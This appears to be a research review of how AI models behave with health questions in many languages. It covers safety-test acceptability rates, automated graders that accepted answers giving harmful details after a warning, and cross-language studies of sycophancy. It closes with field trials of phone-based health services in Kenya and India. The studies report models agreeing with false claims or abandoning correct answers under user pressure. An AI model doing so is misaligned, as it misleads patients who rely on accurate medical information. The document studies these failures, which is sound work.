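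Reviewers judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning relevant and not helpful to someone planning harm. This is a better standard than refusal alone, because a model can also meet it by offering a legal alternative. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The rate tended to be slightly lower in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English rate. On privacy, the rate was lower in English than in several other languages.

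In Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. Kenya's reviewers also found answers that mixed Swahili with English, repeated the prompt or addressed a different question. When asked a harmless question about what to do after someone hacks an online tax account, a model explained how to view transactions, which would have been little use to the victim.

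### Automated graders compared with people

Most refusal tests use another AI model to grade the answers, since people cannot read millions of them. The joint exercise compared an automated grader with human reviewers. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili. Automated graders therefore do not always do worse in languages with less data.

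The grader most often went wrong when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful details. It tended to accept these answers, which human reviewers rejected. It also made simpler mistakes, such as failing to recognize a Swahili refusal that opened with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

The Japanese results show how a high agreement rate can hide serious errors. On one set of prompts, the reviewers judged 111 of 800 answers unacceptable. The grader rejected 52 of these and accepted the other 59. It never rejected an answer that the reviewers had accepted. The two therefore agreed on whether an answer was acceptable about 93% of the time, even though the grader missed more than half of the unacceptable ones.

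Zhang and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues report similar agreement for their own graders, between 92% and 97%. After correction for chance, their agreement is higher than that for the Japanese answers, at roughly 0.8 compared with about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, Zhang and colleagues used native speakers for only three of their languages and Google Translate for the rest.

The joint exercise had weaknesses too. Most languages had few reviewers, and the institutes based their results on a single run. Japan's reviewers could see the automated grade before giving their own, which may have increased agreement between the two. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and reviewers sometimes changed their verdict when they looked at an answer again.

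### Developers' own reports

*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and then only in a few high-resource ones. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages. Developers could publish results for many more languages than outside researchers can afford to test. The brief concerns weapons and cyberattacks, but its main recommendations, to report results separately for each language and to check automated graders in each one before relying on them, would suit health as well.

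Leading developers describe their tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model rarely declined harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic reports better results in the card for Claude Opus 5, with high rates of harmless responses and few unnecessary refusals. These are overall comparisons, so a weakness in one language could easily go unnoticed.

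Suppose a developer tests a model equally in ten languages, and it refuses 98% of harmful requests in nine of them and 60% in the tenth. The average is 94.2%. Leaving the tenth language out of the test would raise the average to 98%. A health ministry choosing an assistant for Hausa speakers would need the Hausa results for both harmful and harmless requests.

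## Experiments on whether models agree with false claims

Someone who has started eating only meat might tell an assistant that this is the healthiest diet and that most plants are toxic. Refusal tests don't cover mistaken users like this, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare how often models agree with false claims in different languages. Small models often agree more in languages with less text, but this varies by model, and some of the difference may come from how researchers measured it.

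### Choosing between two fixed replies

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison, *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, which tested six downloadable models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages. Each prompt states an opinion and invites the model to agree. They prepared 150 prompts on each of 33 topics and translated them with software, which gave 4,950 prompts per language and about 1.1 million tests in total.

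Nineteen of the 38 languages were high-resource, including Spanish, Arabic and Thai. Another 14 were low-resource, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. The remaining five, in the zero-shot tier, were Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Assamese and Odia. None of the languages comes from sub-Saharan Africa.

The models did not write anything. For each prompt, the researchers prepared two replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or declined. On the meat-only diet, the agreeing reply calls it an excellent choice, and the other says that the scientific consensus supports a balanced diet with plants. The researchers then calculated which reply each model was more likely to produce:

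1. Split the reply into tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes.
2. Find the probability that the model gives to each token, based on the prompt and the reply so far.
3. Take the logarithm of each probability and average the results over the whole reply.
4. Count the model as sycophantic on this prompt if the agreeing reply has the higher average.

In symbols, the score of a reply y to a prompt x is:

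S(x, y) = (1 ÷ N) × Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens in the reply, tᵢ is the token in position i, and Σ is the sum over all N tokens. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole reply, so without dividing by N the shorter reply would usually score higher. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts on which the agreeing reply scores higher. The size of the difference does not affect the rate, so scores of −1.20 and −1.21 count the same as scores of −1.20 and −3.00.

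| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Mistral's rate nearly doubled between high-resource and low-resource languages. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M showed almost no difference between the two, but both did much worse in zero-shot languages. Sarvam-M's developers built it for Indian languages, and 11 of the 14 low-resource languages are from South Asia, so its good result in that tier is not surprising. Sarvam-M is also the largest of the six models and had the steepest rise in zero-shot languages. Shah and colleagues conclude that the languages a model is trained on matter more than its size. The results fit that conclusion, but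 six models that differ in many ways can't establish it.

The models' agreement rates rose about as much on dangerous topics as on neutral ones when prompts were in lower-resource languages. Shah and colleagues classed four topics as safety-critical: illegal activities, substance use, revenge and mental health treatment. On these topics, Mistral's agreement rate was 28.8 points higher in zero-shot languages than in high-resource ones, compared with 29.0 points higher on neutral topics. For Qwen, the increases were 19.8 and 18.2 points. A model could still agree less often on dangerous topics overall. In languages such as Khmer and Lao, however, several models chose the agreeing reply on more than 70% of the safety-critical prompts.

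### What the fixed-reply score can miss

A model that scores the agreeing reply higher might still write something different in a real conversation. Many of the prompts also express political or personal opinions, such as the view that authoritarian governments work better than democracies, rather than false claims. Health topics are spread across the three levels of sensitivity, with diet among the neutral topics and treatment choices among the controversial ones. The published rates do not separate health from other topics.

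A bigger concern is that some models may have been choosing at random. A model that understood nothing would pick the agreeing reply about half the time, and several of the rates in the table are close to 50%. Mistral's increase from 28.0% to 52.8% could mean that it was more sycophantic toward users who write in low-resource languages, or that it had trouble telling the two replies apart. Both would be bad for users, but more training to disagree with false claims would do little for a model that cannot read the language.

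Random choice does not explain rates above 70%, but repetition of the user's words might. In the published examples, the agreeing reply repeats more of them, and language models tend to give repeated text a high probability. A model that processes Khmer poorly may depend more on repetition and so favor the agreeing reply regardless of its meaning. Shah and colleagues did not test this, but could by adding a disagreeing reply that repeats the same words.

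The way a model splits words into tokens can also distort the score. Suppose a model gives a word a 1% chance. If the word is a single token, its log probability is −4.6. If the word is four tokens and the last three are obvious from the first, the total is still −4.6, but the average per token is about −1.2, so the word lowers the reply's average much less. This can bias a comparison between a technical refusal and a friendly agreement, because their words may split very differently.

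Two volunteers per language checked the translations and gave the same rating about 90% of the time. The share of translations they considered faithful would be more informative.

### Tokenizer fertility

Shah and colleagues attribute much of the problem to tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens a model uses per word. In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, sycophancy tended to be higher in languages with higher fertility. The researchers argue that splitting words into many fragments makes a model represent their meaning less well, so what it learned about disagreeing in English does not carry over. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, which split Indian languages more efficiently, did well in those languages, which Shah and colleagues describe as causal evidence.

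This is still only a correlation. Languages whose text models split into many fragments usually also have little training text. Sarvam-M had both a better tokenizer and extra training on Indian languages, and either could explain its results.

Fertility is a doubtful measure for some languages because Shah and colleagues counted words by the spaces between them. Khmer, Lao and Burmese, three of the five zero-shot languages, are not normally written with spaces between words. A whole phrase can therefore count as one word, which makes fertility look very high however well the tokenizer works. Thai, Chinese and Japanese, which are in the high-resource tier, have the same problem.

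Adding language family and script also improved the researchers' predictions. For Mistral, resource tier alone accounted for 67% of the variation between languages, and adding family and script raised this to 88%. But the 38 languages belong to ten families and use 18 scripts, 13 of which are each used by only one of the languages, so adding these categories would bring the prediction closer to the data even if they had no real effect.

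A proper test would be to train two models that differ only in their tokenizers. The result matters to developers because they can train an existing model on more Khmer text fairly easily, but changing its tokenizer usually requires much more retraining.

### Polite wording and opinion prompts

The wording of a claim may matter as much as its language. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (Sattigeri, 2026) tested four small models on 50 prompts, each offering a choice between an agreeing answer and a better one. The models chose the agreeing answer on 16–22% of prompts in Hindi and 0–8% in English. The Hindi prompts were adapted to the culture, mostly by making them more formal. For example, an everyday phrase for "I think" was replaced with a more formal "I believe".

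Sattigeri also gave one model a literal Hindi translation of the English prompts. The model chose the agreeing answer on one of the 50 literal prompts and eight of the 50 adapted ones. This suggests that it responded more to deferential wording than to Hindi. If so, a test that translates blunt English questions word for word would underestimate how often assistants agree with false claims from people who address them politely.

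The evidence for this is weak because it comes from one model and a difference of seven prompts. Some prompts are also flawed. In one, the user says that India has 28 states, which is true, and the supposedly sycophantic answer is that it has only 28. The two Hindi versions of this prompt are identical. The results are also inconsistent, since Llama's Hindi rate is 20% in every category but 21.7% overall.

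How often a model agrees with an opinion can vary a great deal, even between large languages. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad, 2026) tested three commercial models on 353 opinions about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. Each prompt said that a friend held the opinion and asked whether the model agreed, disagreed or was neutral. The table shows how often the models agreed.

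| Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| Arabic | 21% | 45% | 36% |
| Chinese | 8% | 18% | 43% |
| French | 12% | 18% | 43% |
| Spanish | 4% | 25% | 35% |
| Portuguese | 6% | 10% | 2% |

The amount of training text cannot explain much of the difference between languages. Spanish and Portuguese are closely related and both have plenty of training text, yet Gemini agreed with 35% of the opinions in Spanish and 2% in Portuguese. GPT-4o mini agreed most often in Arabic and never disagreed in that language.

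It is unclear whether these answers were sycophantic. Most of the opinions were not factual claims, and the prompts attributed them to a friend rather than the user. A model's agreement with an antifeminist opinion in Arabic may reflect its Arabic training text rather than sycophancy. Testing the same model with the opposite opinion would help distinguish the two, because a model that agreed with both would clearly be following the prompt. The three models date from 2024. Another model, GPT-4o, classified their answers, and people checked its classifications only in English and Arabic, with 50 answers in each language.

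### Four outcomes under pressure

None of these tests shows whether a model that agreed with a false claim could have answered correctly if asked neutrally. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) checked this by asking each question twice, first neutrally and then with a challenge to the model's answer. They tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese.

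The multiple-choice questions came from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and Global MMLU, which covers academic subjects including medicine. There were 100 from each in every language. The challenges took four forms:

- telling the model that its answer was incorrect and asking it to reconsider
- saying that most people disagreed
- expressing doubt and asking whether the model was sure
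- adding that it would mean a lot to the user if the model reconsidered

None of the challenges suggested a different answer. Pokharel and Agrawal sorted the results into four groups by whether the model's answer was correct before the challenge and whether the model then changed it.

| | Kept its answer | Changed its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | Robust | True sycophancy |
| Wrong at first | Honest uncertainty | Uninformed deference |

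"Honest uncertainty" is a generous name, since it includes a model that is confidently wrong and refuses to budge. On TruthfulQA, the results across all languages and challenges were:

| Model | Robust | True sycophancy | Honest uncertainty | Uninformed deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 mini | 60.5% | 16.5% | 8.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.8% | 22.9% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 23.4% | 11.0% | 41.2% |

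The true sycophancy rate is the share of a model's initially correct answers that it then abandons. GPT was right at first in 77.0% of trials (60.5 + 16.5) and abandoned its correct answer in 16.5% of all trials, so its rate is 16.5 ÷ 77.0, or 21.4%. Counting every changed answer would give 31.2% (16.5 + 14.7), but nearly half of those changes began with a wrong answer.

The difference is larger for Llama. It changed its answer in 64.6% of trials, but its first answer was wrong almost two-thirds of the time. Training Llama to keep its first answer would not give it the facts it lacked, and might lead it to keep more of its wrong answers.

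Changing a wrong answer after someone says it is wrong can be reasonable. When challenged, GPT and Llama both changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT changed 64% of its wrong answers and 21% of its right ones, while Llama changed 79% and 49%.

In about 40–45% of cases of uninformed deference, the model moved to the correct answer. This is close to the rate for picking at random from the remaining options, which would be a third if there were four options and half if there were three. Pressure still made the models less accurate overall. On TruthfulQA, GPT's accuracy would fall from 77% to about 67%, because it gave up more correct answers than it gained.

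The challenges in this experiment did not include specific false claims, although people with false health beliefs often state what they believe. A model told only that its diabetes advice is wrong might pick any alternative, whereas a model told that ginger cures diabetes has a particular false claim to agree with. Pokharel and Agrawal acknowledge that prompts containing such claims could produce different results.

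All six languages are also well resourced. Models have less knowledge in languages such as Hausa and Tigrinya, so uninformed deference is probably more common there. True sycophancy could be more or less common.

### Why Qwen gave in most often in English

Qwen was most accurate in English, but it also abandoned more correct answers in English than in any other language tested. On TruthfulQA, its true sycophancy rate was 64.3% in English, 45.9% in French, 21.8% in Chinese and 10.4% in Japanese.

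A lack of knowledge can't directly explain this gap, because the rate leaves out questions that Qwen first got wrong. The questions it answered correctly in Japanese might have been easier, but that would account for only a small part of the gap. Qwen got 70 questions right in English and 60 in Japanese. Even if it gave in on all ten of the extra English questions, removing them would lower its English rate only to about 58%.

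Pokharel and Agrawal conclude that Qwen's ability to withstand pressure differs between languages for reasons other than accuracy, but they did not find the cause. Qwen may have learned to defer to users mainly in English, because English dominates preference training. Comparing Qwen before and after preference training would test this. The Japanese challenges may also have sounded less forceful than the English ones, which native speakers could check by rating the force of each challenge.

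The other two models behaved differently. GPT's rates on TruthfulQA ranged only from 16% in Russian to 26% in English, while Llama gave in most often in Russian on both tests. Shah and colleagues, who also tested Qwen 2.5 7B, found more agreement in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Their finding is consistent with the English result, because English and Japanese are both high-resource and agreeing with an opinion is different from abandoning a correct answer. But developers cannot assume English is the safest language for every kind of sycophancy.

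### Instructions that help models hold firm

Pokharel and Agrawal tried adding four instructions to the challenges. The table shows the change in the true sycophancy rate on TruthfulQA, in percentage points.

| Added instruction | GPT | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not change the answer just because someone disagrees | −16.4 | −13.1 | +3.5 |
| Reconsider because others say the answer may be wrong | −5.3 | −19.1 | +1.8 |
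| Reason step by step before answering | −14.7 | −24.9 | −22.0 |
| Reason briefly in English before answering | −18.2 | −26.7 | −22.6 |

Asking for reasoning worked better overall than telling a model to resist. With English reasoning, GPT's rate dropped from 21.4% to 3.2%, while Llama's was still 26.1%. Telling Llama not to give in slightly raised its rate. Pokharel and Agrawal also calculated that choosing the best instruction for each of the four cells would improve the results by at most 0.4 points over using the same one throughout.

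When GPT reasoned in English and its answers were not challenged, its accuracy rose from 79.5% to 87.8% on the academic questions but fell slightly on TruthfulQA, from 77.0% to 76.2%. Higher accuracy therefore does not explain why English reasoning made GPT hold to its TruthfulQA answers more firmly when challenged.

The instructions also made models less likely to change wrong answers. English reasoning reduced changes by about 31 points in the true sycophancy cell and 23 points in the uninformed deference cell, where some changes would have been corrections. A health service that adopted English reasoning should check final accuracy as well as how often the assistant gives in.

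It is unclear whether the approach would work in Amharic. The model would have to understand the Amharic question before reasoning about it in English, and any misreading would carry over into the answer.

### False assumptions about cancer

Tests of health claims in lower-resource languages are rare. *Safer in Translation?* (Palnitkar, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) used 500 patient questions from Cancer-Myth, an English benchmark, that contain false assumptions about cancer. A native speaker translated them into each of five Indian languages. The table shows how often three OpenAI models fully corrected the assumption.

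| Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 47.5% | 75.1% | 84.5% |
| Marathi | 22.0% | 73.3% | 78.0% |
| Telugu | 14.4% | 51.0% | 82.1% |
| Malayalam | 15.2% | 56.3% | 85.6% |
| Tamil | 10.0% | 45.7% | 85.3% |

GPT-4o corrected false claims far more often than GPT-3.5, especially in Tamil, where the correction rate rose from 10.0% to 85.3%. The differences between languages also shrank. This is encouraging for people who use a fairly capable model in these languages, but it suggests that a health service that chooses an older or cheaper model could expose some users to many more errors.

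The comparison with English is much less convincing. GPT-4o corrected 5.8% of the assumptions in the original English benchmark, which would make it about 15 times as likely to correct one in Hindi. Palnitkar and colleagues suggest that the grammar of Indian languages makes corrections easier. A simpler explanation is that the benchmark's creators designed its questions to mislead models in English, and translation made them less misleading. The English figure also comes from the earlier study's full set of questions, and Palnitkar and colleagues say that it is not directly comparable. They could make a direct comparison by asking the models the same 500 questions in English.

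The high scores may be somewhat inflated because GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, using English instructions. Bilingual reviewers checked only a sample of the grades.

*CLINIC* (2025), a health benchmark in 15 languages, covers more of the languages where reliable information is scarce, including Hausa, Somali, Swahili and Nepali. It reports sycophancy in each language as a similarity score, which is harder to interpret than a count of the false claims a model accepts. It also predates the models released in 2026.

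### Corrections that readers miss

Even when a model corrects a false claim, the user may not notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The prompts contained false statements from academic subjects, including medicine. Some prompts asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a supposed student or professor asked for search terms or papers about the statement, so the model had to point out the error without being asked.

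The models objected in 65.3% of their answers to the students and professors. They objected less often to statements from a textbook than to ones from a friend. Many objections were indirect, such as calling a false statement an oversimplification. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most objections had no explicit correction. Models mixed objections with praise or agreement in 29.4% of answers, and Gemini did this in 60.1% of its answers.

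An experiment with 300 people tested whether the wording of a correction matters. Speakers of English, German and Chinese rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's answer. Even after an explicit correction, English speakers rated the statement as inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, compared with 28.7% after an indirect one. The German results were similar (43.8% and 28.6%). Many participants may have skimmed past the correction because they were looking for useful search terms. The answers averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained objections.

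Chinese speakers responded differently. Explicit corrections did not reliably change their ratings, but answers that first agreed and then objected indirectly did. Only about 25 people saw each type of answer in each language, and the statements differed between languages, so this may be a chance result. The experiment left out Yoruba and Hindi because the models did not consistently write natural-sounding text in them. Even so, the Chinese result is a reason not to assume that Yoruba speakers would misunderstand an indirect correction.

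Starting a model's answer with "Wait a minute", or the equivalent in the user's language, made some models object more often to false claims, but it also led to more objections to true ones. A model giving health advice could therefore cast doubt on a correct belief about vaccines, so any test of the method needs to include both true and false claims.

### Longer conversations and missing tests

Most of these experiments involve a single claim or one challenge, but a worried patient may press the same point several times. *FIGS* (2026) tested conversations with five user messages each. Only 6% of the sycophancy failures were in the model's first reply, and 57–63% were in the last two. This pattern partly reflects the experiment's design, because the pressure increased as the conversations went on. Still, it suggests, as Shah and colleagues expect, that their single-prompt rates could be too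 low for real conversations. *SPINE* (2026) tests longer conversations, with up to 25 turns and challenges based on what the model has just written.

Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to medicine. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) covers 1.2 million trials with physician-reviewed false medical claims. The user either included the claim in the question or used it to challenge the model's first answer. Only the second setup can show that the model gave up a correct answer.

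*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) uses simulated patients who describe their symptoms and then repeat a belief about the diagnosis over three turns. The beliefs have five levels of error, so researchers can check whether models resist an absurd belief more than a nearly correct one. Some simulated patients express no belief, which helps separate the effect of the belief from the effect of continuing the conversation.

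No published study appears to have tested how today's leading models respond to false health claims over several turns in a low-resource language. *Pushback in a Haystack* comes closest in language and model because it tested GPT-5.5 in Yoruba, but newer models have overtaken that model, and the study used academic statements and single replies. The effect of sycophancy on health answers in Hausa or Tigrinya therefore remains largely unmeasured.

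A first test doesn't need to be very large. Researchers could collect 200 false health beliefs that are common among Hausa speakers, ask a model about each one neutrally, and then start a separate conversation in which the user repeats the belief five times. Doing this in Hausa and English would produce 2,400 replies per model. If bilingual clinicians spent two minutes on each reply, grading would take 80 hours. Adding a matching set of true beliefs would double the work, but would show whether a model that resists false claims has simply become more inclined to disagree.

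## Field trials and usage records of assistants in local languages

The best evidence for the filling hypothesis comes from health services that people already use on their phones. Field trials of these services can measure whether someone who asks about swollen legs learns something and goes to a clinic, which tests of models alone cannot do. Most are much narrower than ChatGPT. They cover a few health topics, use approved material and often have nurses who can take over.

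### How PROMPTS handles a text message

PROMPTS is a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers, run by the Kenyan nonprofit Jacaranda Health. It began by sending appointment reminders. Women replied with questions, such as whether they could eat avocados, and Jacaranda hired nurses to answer them. The number of questions has since grown from fewer than 100 a day to 15,000, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). Patients of public clinics in 24 Kenyan counties use the service, which works on basic phones without an internet connection.

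Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, describe how it worked when they tested it:

1. A woman enrolls, usually at a clinic, and chooses English or Swahili.
2. She receives advice and reminders suited to her stage of pregnancy, roughly 10 to 40 texts a month before the birth and about 10 a month in the following year.
3. If she sends a question, software assigns it an intent (what she wants to know) and a priority level.
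4. The system answers about 86% of messages automatically.
5. It passes the rest to trained staff, who work around the clock and respond to high-priority cases within a minute.

A question about avocados would normally get an automatic reply, but a message about a headache and swollen legs should go to a nurse, because these can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a life-threatening complication of pregnancy. The system now flags about 7% of messages as possibly urgent and sends them straight to nurses, who can read the sender's earlier questions and call her.

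At 15,000 questions a day, 7% is 1,050 urgent messages. Jacaranda employs 18 nurses, who also check the automatic answers. Even if all 18 worked eight hours every day, each would have about 58 urgent messages per shift, or one every eight minutes. Expanding the service to another language would therefore require more nurses who speak it, as well as a model that works in it.

PROMPTS can also interpret Sheng, a mixture of English and Swahili popular in Nairobi, so a system can be built to handle code-switching. Jacaranda has made versions for speakers of Twi and Hausa. eHealth Africa, its partner in Nigeria, reports that Jacaranda has extended the language model behind the service to Hausa and Yoruba. The Kenyan trial can't show how well these versions work.

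### Results of the PROMPTS trial

Vatsa and colleagues randomly divided 40 health facilities in eight Kenyan counties into two groups. They invited pregnant women at one group of facilities to join PROMPTS and did not introduce it at the others. Interviewers called the 6,139 participants late in pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after the birth. About 85% of the women from the PROMPTS facilities said they had received texts with pregnancy advice, compared with 9% of women from the other facilities.

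The researchers combined related survey answers into six indices. The table shows the differences between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much women's scores typically vary.

| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Preparation for birth | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Seeking routine care | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| Seeking care for danger signs | Not significant | −0.01 to 0.08 |
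| Newborn care | 0.09 | 0.07 to 0.12 |
| Content of care after birth | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |

The improvements were small. Women offered PROMPTS could name an average of 2.04 signs of labor, compared with 1.81 in the other group. They answered 71% of questions about danger signs in pregnancy correctly, compared with 67%, but did no better on danger signs after birth or in newborns. Of the women offered PROMPTS, 22% reached a health facility less than two hours before giving birth, compared with 25% in the other group.

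The result for danger signs is the most relevant to emergencies. The trial did not find a clear increase in the number of women who sought care for these signs, but the confidence interval includes a modest benefit, so the trial does not show that PROMPTS failed. A policy expert at a Kenyan health coalition that includes Jacaranda told NPR about women who used PROMPTS to recognize pre-eclampsia, and about a mother whose baby turned out to have jaundice after the service sent them to a clinic. Such cases may well be common, but the trial does not confirm that they are.

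The women reported their own behavior and knew whether they were receiving the texts, which may have influenced their answers. The trial was also too small to measure effects on health. It tested the whole package, so most of the gains could have come from the reminders and scheduled advice rather than the question service. 95% of the participants could read English or Swahili easily, so the trial provides little evidence about women who can't.

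The technology has also changed since data collection ended in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. PROMPTS now uses a customized large language model, which may interpret more questions correctly but could also make mistakes that the older system did not. A new trial could measure what the answers contribute by assigning some women to the full service and others to the scheduled texts alone.

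Promotional claims about PROMPTS are much stronger than the trial results. AI4D, a program that promotes AI for development, credits PROMPTS with a 20% increase in attendance at prenatal checkups. Vatsa and colleagues assumed an average of 4.12 visits, with a standard deviation of 1.73, when they planned their trial. If the claim refers to the number of visits, a 20% increase would be about 0.8 of a visit, or nearly half a standard deviation. The trial's index of routine care rose by 0.07. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the index includes other kinds of care, but the randomized trial is the better guide.

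The most obvious danger is a missed emergency. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher, asked NPR whether anyone would notice if the system treated an urgent message as routine, and how quickly. On a day with 15,000 questions, the system would leave 13,950 unflagged. If one in 1,000 of those described an emergency (a hypothetical rate), the system would fail to flag emergencies for about 14 women a day. Some of them might still reach a nurse through the ordinary queue, and checks of automatic answers could catch others, but perhaps too late in an emergency such as bleeding.

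### A chatbot for health workers in Rajasthan

Some services give information to health workers instead of patients. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2024) tested a WhatsApp chatbot for India's Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs). These volunteers get three or four weeks of initial training, and each serves about 1,000 people. The chatbot searches government guidelines and training manuals that doctors chose, and OpenAI's GPT-4 writes an answer from the results. If the search finds nothing suitable, the chatbot replies that it has no answer and forwards the question to several nurse-midwives. Once at least three agree on an answer, the chatbot sends it to the ASHA.

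In a pilot, field workers asked 374 questions in Hindi and reviewed the responses:

| Response | Number |
|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 273 |
| Accurate but incomplete | 17 |
| Inaccurate | 9 |
| "I don't know" | 75 |

The chatbot answered 299 questions and got nine (3%) wrong. Three of the errors came from inconsistencies in the government-approved documents, such as different doses of the same drug. Two doctors who assessed other sets of answers gave them average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%. Doctors may notice mistakes that field workers miss, so the true error rate is probably higher than 3%.

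Language problems caused most of the "I don't know" responses, even though Hindi has far more text and tools than Tigrinya or Hausa. The software translated "ASHA" as "hope", its Hindi meaning, and misheard "Antara", a contraceptive injection, as "Anna". The team then gave GPT-4 both the Hindi question and its English translation, and added a small dictionary of misheard words. This helped when a worker asked about a baby's slow breathing and the software wrote "slow mother-in-law", because the two Hindi words differ by a single nasal sound. The chatbot pointed out the likely error and answered the intended question.

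Twenty ASHAs then used the chatbot for 107 days and sent 1,761 messages. One worker sent 555, and two sent none. More than half of the messages (1,040) were taps on questions the chatbot suggested, so the records only partly show what the workers wanted to know.

The chatbot forwarded 264 medical questions to 15 nurse-midwives, who were not paid for this work and had to fit it around their jobs. They ignored most of the requests, and enough of them agreed on an answer for only 19 questions. Those answers took 59 hours on average to arrive, and by then the ASHAs had usually found the information elsewhere. PROMPTS uses similar software to pass on questions, but Jacaranda employs nurses to answer them.

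The ASHAs liked the chatbot. Supervisors had scolded some of them for not knowing basic facts, and several found it hard to ask male doctors about women's sexual health. The chatbot let these workers ask questions they had been afraid to ask, even when a supervisor knew the answer. When it asked whether an answer was helpful, 95.7% of the responses were "yes". But an ASHA who doesn't know the correct dose can't tell when a clear, friendly answer gives the wrong one.

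Ramjee and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not show whether the chatbot helped the workers learn more or treat people better. A trial would also need to test the chatbot in the local language. Sixteen of the 18 ASHAs interviewed knew Mewari as well as Hindi, and one said that typing in Hindi was difficult. A chatbot that is useful in Hindi could still leave out patients who speak only Mewari.

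### Vaccine chatbots and their comparison groups

A larger experiment tested a chatbot on Facebook Messenger for people in Kenya and Nigeria who had not been vaccinated against COVID-19. More than 22,000 people used it, according to allAfrica's *AI Chatbots Can Boost Public Health in Africa*. The team held focus groups beforehand to learn what worried people about the vaccines.

One of the researchers explains the design in the Center for Global Development's *The US Just Changed Vaccine Guidance. Can AI Help Families Decide?* The researchers first tested several replies to people's concerns and chose the best reply to each. They then compared the improved chatbot with one that gave fixed messages in the style of public service announcements. The improved version raised willingness and intention to get vaccinated by 4–5%, with the largest effects among people who were most hesitant at the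 start.

Both groups used a chatbot and received messages in favor of vaccination, so the difference between them suggests that answering people's own concerns helped. The researchers measured only what people said they would do, so it is unclear how many got vaccinated.

The experiment provides less evidence about AI assistants. Its chatbot used scripted replies, so it could not invent a side effect or agree with a user's false claim about infertility. It also worked only in English, so Hausa speakers in northern Nigeria, where the polio vaccine boycott began, could use it only if they read English.

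A newer trial compared AI chatbots with standard written materials. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) reports that the chatbots made hesitant parents more likely to say they would vaccinate their children against HPV, but the written materials worked just as well. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the study's senior author, argued that comparing a chatbot with nothing is not a fair test.

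A low-resource language may have no standard health leaflet to compare a chatbot with. The chatbot could then look very successful compared with whatever people find on YouTube, even though a translated leaflet might have done as much for less money. A trial in Tigrinya could give one group a chatbot and another a translated leaflet, while a third group searched as usual. If the chatbot and the leaflet had the same effect, a health ministry could start with the leaflet.

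Some trials have measured actual vaccinations. *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, a trial among South Asians in Hong Kong, found that about 68% of the chatbot group got a flu vaccine within three months of the program's end, compared with 2% of the control group. An earlier Hong Kong trial of a chatbot for older adults found a much smaller difference, 50.5% compared with 35.5%. The first result is promising for minority groups, but an effect this large needs to be replicated elsewhere before anyone relies on it.

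The Vaccine Confidence Project's *Evaluating the effectiveness of multilingual COVID-19 vaccine chatbots* describes trials in Thailand, Hong Kong, Singapore and Japan with 2,045 vaccine-hesitant adults who had unvaccinated children or elderly relatives. It concludes that chatbots might help identify why the most hesitant people reject or delay vaccination, which would be useful to a health service even if the chatbots changed few minds.

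### Languages with few or no trials

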